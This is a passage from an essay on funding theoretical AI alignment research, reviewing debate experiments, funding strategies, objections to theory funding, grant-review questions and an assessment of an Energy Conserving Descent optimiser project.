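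In the 2018 paper's experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59% with random pixels and 89% when two debaters chose them. This shows that a limited judge can learn from a contest, although revealing a pixel is very different from making an argument.

Results with written arguments are mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. The next year, Julian Michael and colleagues tested longer debates about stories that the judges could not read in full. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that might be wrong.

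Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on similar questions in 2024. Human judges' accuracy rose from 60% without any arguments to 88% with debate, and model judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on more kinds of tasks that year. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, but they consistently did better than judges answering alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't.

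In most of the successful experiments, the debaters had more information than the judge and could quote the story to prove a point. The theorems instead cover questions where the judge has the information but can't do the reasoning. So the experiments support debate as a method for some tasks, but they provide little evidence about the theorems' guarantee. Complexity theory's best contribution so far is probably to the design of the protocols. It showed exactly how much work the first version required of an honest debater, and after people ran into obfuscated arguments, it provided a precise problem to solve.

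### Starting from a discipline or from a problem

A funder can start from a discipline and ask what its experts could contribute, as MAISI does. This can turn up tools that alignment researchers wouldn't know to request. Singular learning theory probably came to alignment this way, through mathematicians who already knew the geometry. But experts may pick the part of alignment that suits their tool, as happened with some of the hopes for using Shapley values in data selection.

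A funder who starts from a problem asks for anything that solves it, so the request usually includes a test of success. Christiano and colleagues wanted a robot to do a backflip that nobody could specify, and they borrowed an existing choice model. Debate also began with a problem, which was how to supervise systems that can do more than their supervisors. However, people who start from a problem tend to search the fields they already know.

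Most of the six imports seem to have started from a problem. This is weak evidence for starting that way, because there is no count of the failures and because a tool chosen for a particular job will look successful sooner. The Alignment Project recruits by discipline, then gives each discipline a list of safety problems. This combination seems sensible, but it would work better if each applicant also named someone who has the problem, such as an engineer who would use the result, and that person helped write the test of success.

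### Objections to funding theory

A large fund gives researchers a reason to describe their existing work as alignment. In 2020, the economist Kyle Myers estimated that it took a substantial amount of expected funding to get scientists to change topic even slightly, based on how they responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics. A grant of £450,000 may therefore do little to redirect an established professor, but it could pay for a younger researcher who has no existing programme to protect.

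Myers also estimated that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which might more than offset the extra cost. Relabelled research isn't always a waste, since all borrowed theory is old research applied to a new problem. The bad case is a project whose work plan would be the same without the word "alignment". Reviewers can ask for one theorem or experiment that the applicant would not otherwise have attempted.

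A more serious objection is that most useful alignment research is empirical. Researchers can test an idea on a current model in days, while some theories take years to produce anything a developer can use. The founders of Resolution, who believe strongly in theory, concede that none of the non-profits working on alignment theory has yet affected deep learning at the largest scale. They also think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, which would leave little time for slow research.

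They reply that experiments can't show how a system will behave in situations nobody can set up in advance, such as long real-world tasks, so developers need a reason to expect good behaviour to carry over. They also argue that AI systems have become good enough at mathematics to speed up theoretical work, and that proofs help researchers filter out illusory progress.

If proofs do become cheap, it makes sense to spend more on the work that remains expensive. The founders of Resolution suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Proving more theorems about a kind of learner that nobody trains would not make the theory more useful, so some of the money saved on proofs should pay for people who can check assumptions.

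Another reply is that theory serves as insurance. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that outside work that is foundational and uncorrelated with the dominant methods becomes especially important if those methods don't scale as the company expects. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) describe the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano leads, as working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods completely fail.

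The insurance argument is the most convincing, because it requires only that some theory might work where the experiments fail. But it doesn't justify relying on a theorem before anyone has checked that it applies. Resolution hopes to prove that certain training methods are safe under assumptions about the training process, then bring practice as close as possible to those assumptions, even if they don't strictly hold. It does not plan to prove guarantees for neural networks. To know how much confidence its approach justifies, researchers would need to measure how far practice still is from the assumptions and work out how quickly the guarantee weakens with that distance. A funder could make both tasks part of the grant.

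### Questions for a grant reviewer

1. Which decision about an AI system would the result change, and who would make that decision?
2. Does the applicant promise a vocabulary, a method, a prediction or a guarantee?
3. Which assumption is most likely to fail in a large neural network, and what is the smallest experiment that would reveal this?
4. What is the best way to do the job without the theory?
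5. What would the team do with the grant that it would not do anyway?
6. Who on the team knows the theory well enough to say when it no longer applies, and does anyone have access to the necessary models and data?
7. What will the team publish if the idea fails?

A weak answer to the third question should count heavily against a project if its researchers promise a guarantee. It matters less if they promise only a method, because they can demonstrate its value by showing that it outperforms the alternative from the fourth question.

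### Assessing one funded project

Silverstein and Ganguli's project uses Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. Ordinary training resembles a ball that rolls downhill with friction and comes to rest in some valley, which is hard to predict. In ECD, the parameters move like a ball without friction. Its total energy never changes, so it never gets stuck, and physicists can calculate how much of its time it should spend in each place. For an ordinary frictionless ball with total energy $E$, moving in $d$ dimensions over a landscape of height $V(\theta)$, the share of time spent near $\theta$ is proportional to

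$$\big(E - V(\theta)\big)^{d/2 - 1}.$$

ECD uses a different formula for the energy, chosen so that the ball spends most of its time where the loss is low.

The project aims to guarantee a known probability distribution over the results of training. UK AISI hopes developers could use this guarantee to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. The first two questions therefore have good answers.

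The assumption most likely to fail is that the ball visits every place its energy allows. For two parameters with loss $(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)/2$ and a total energy of 1, the formula predicts that the ball will cover a disc of radius $\sqrt{2}$ evenly and so spend half its time within a distance of 1 from the centre. But if the ball starts exactly 1 from the centre and moves sideways at speed 1, it circles forever without getting any closer to the minimum.

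The cause is symmetry. The bowl looks the same from every direction, so a frictionless ball rolling in it keeps its angular momentum. Transformers have similar symmetries. An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector, and rotating both in the same way leaves the result unchanged. The project will test a change to the attention blocks, and since its title includes "symmetry breaking", the change is probably meant to solve this problem. If so, the team already knows where its theory is weakest, which is a good sign. The team also has the right expertise, since Silverstein is a physicist and Ganguli has long studied the theory of neural networks.

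UK AISI's public description doesn't name a baseline, but AdamW with the same compute would be suitable. On Wang and Murfet's bracket task, the team could train 200 small networks with ECD and count how many learn each of the two algorithms that fit the training data. The standard error on that share would be at most 3.5 percentage points. The team would have to calculate the predicted share beforehand, which may be the hardest part because it requires measuring the volume of complicated regions in parameter space. It should also check whether counting the outcomes of a few low-compute AdamW runs predicts later runs equally well.

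Two problems would remain even if the test succeeded. First, the guarantee covers only networks trained with ECD, so developers would have to switch optimisers, and they will not do that unless ECD performs about as well as the one they use now. UK AISI has sensibly included tests at a meaningful scale. Second, a distribution over parameters is useful for alignment only if someone can tell which parameters belong to an aligned model, and nobody can yet do this for a large network.

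The project still deserves a grant of ordinary size, because a small experiment could disprove its main claim. The funder should pay for the comparison on small networks first and release the money for larger runs if the predicted and observed shares agree. If they don't agree, but ECD trains networks as well as AdamW, the team has a new optimiser, which an alignment research fund has little reason to pay for.
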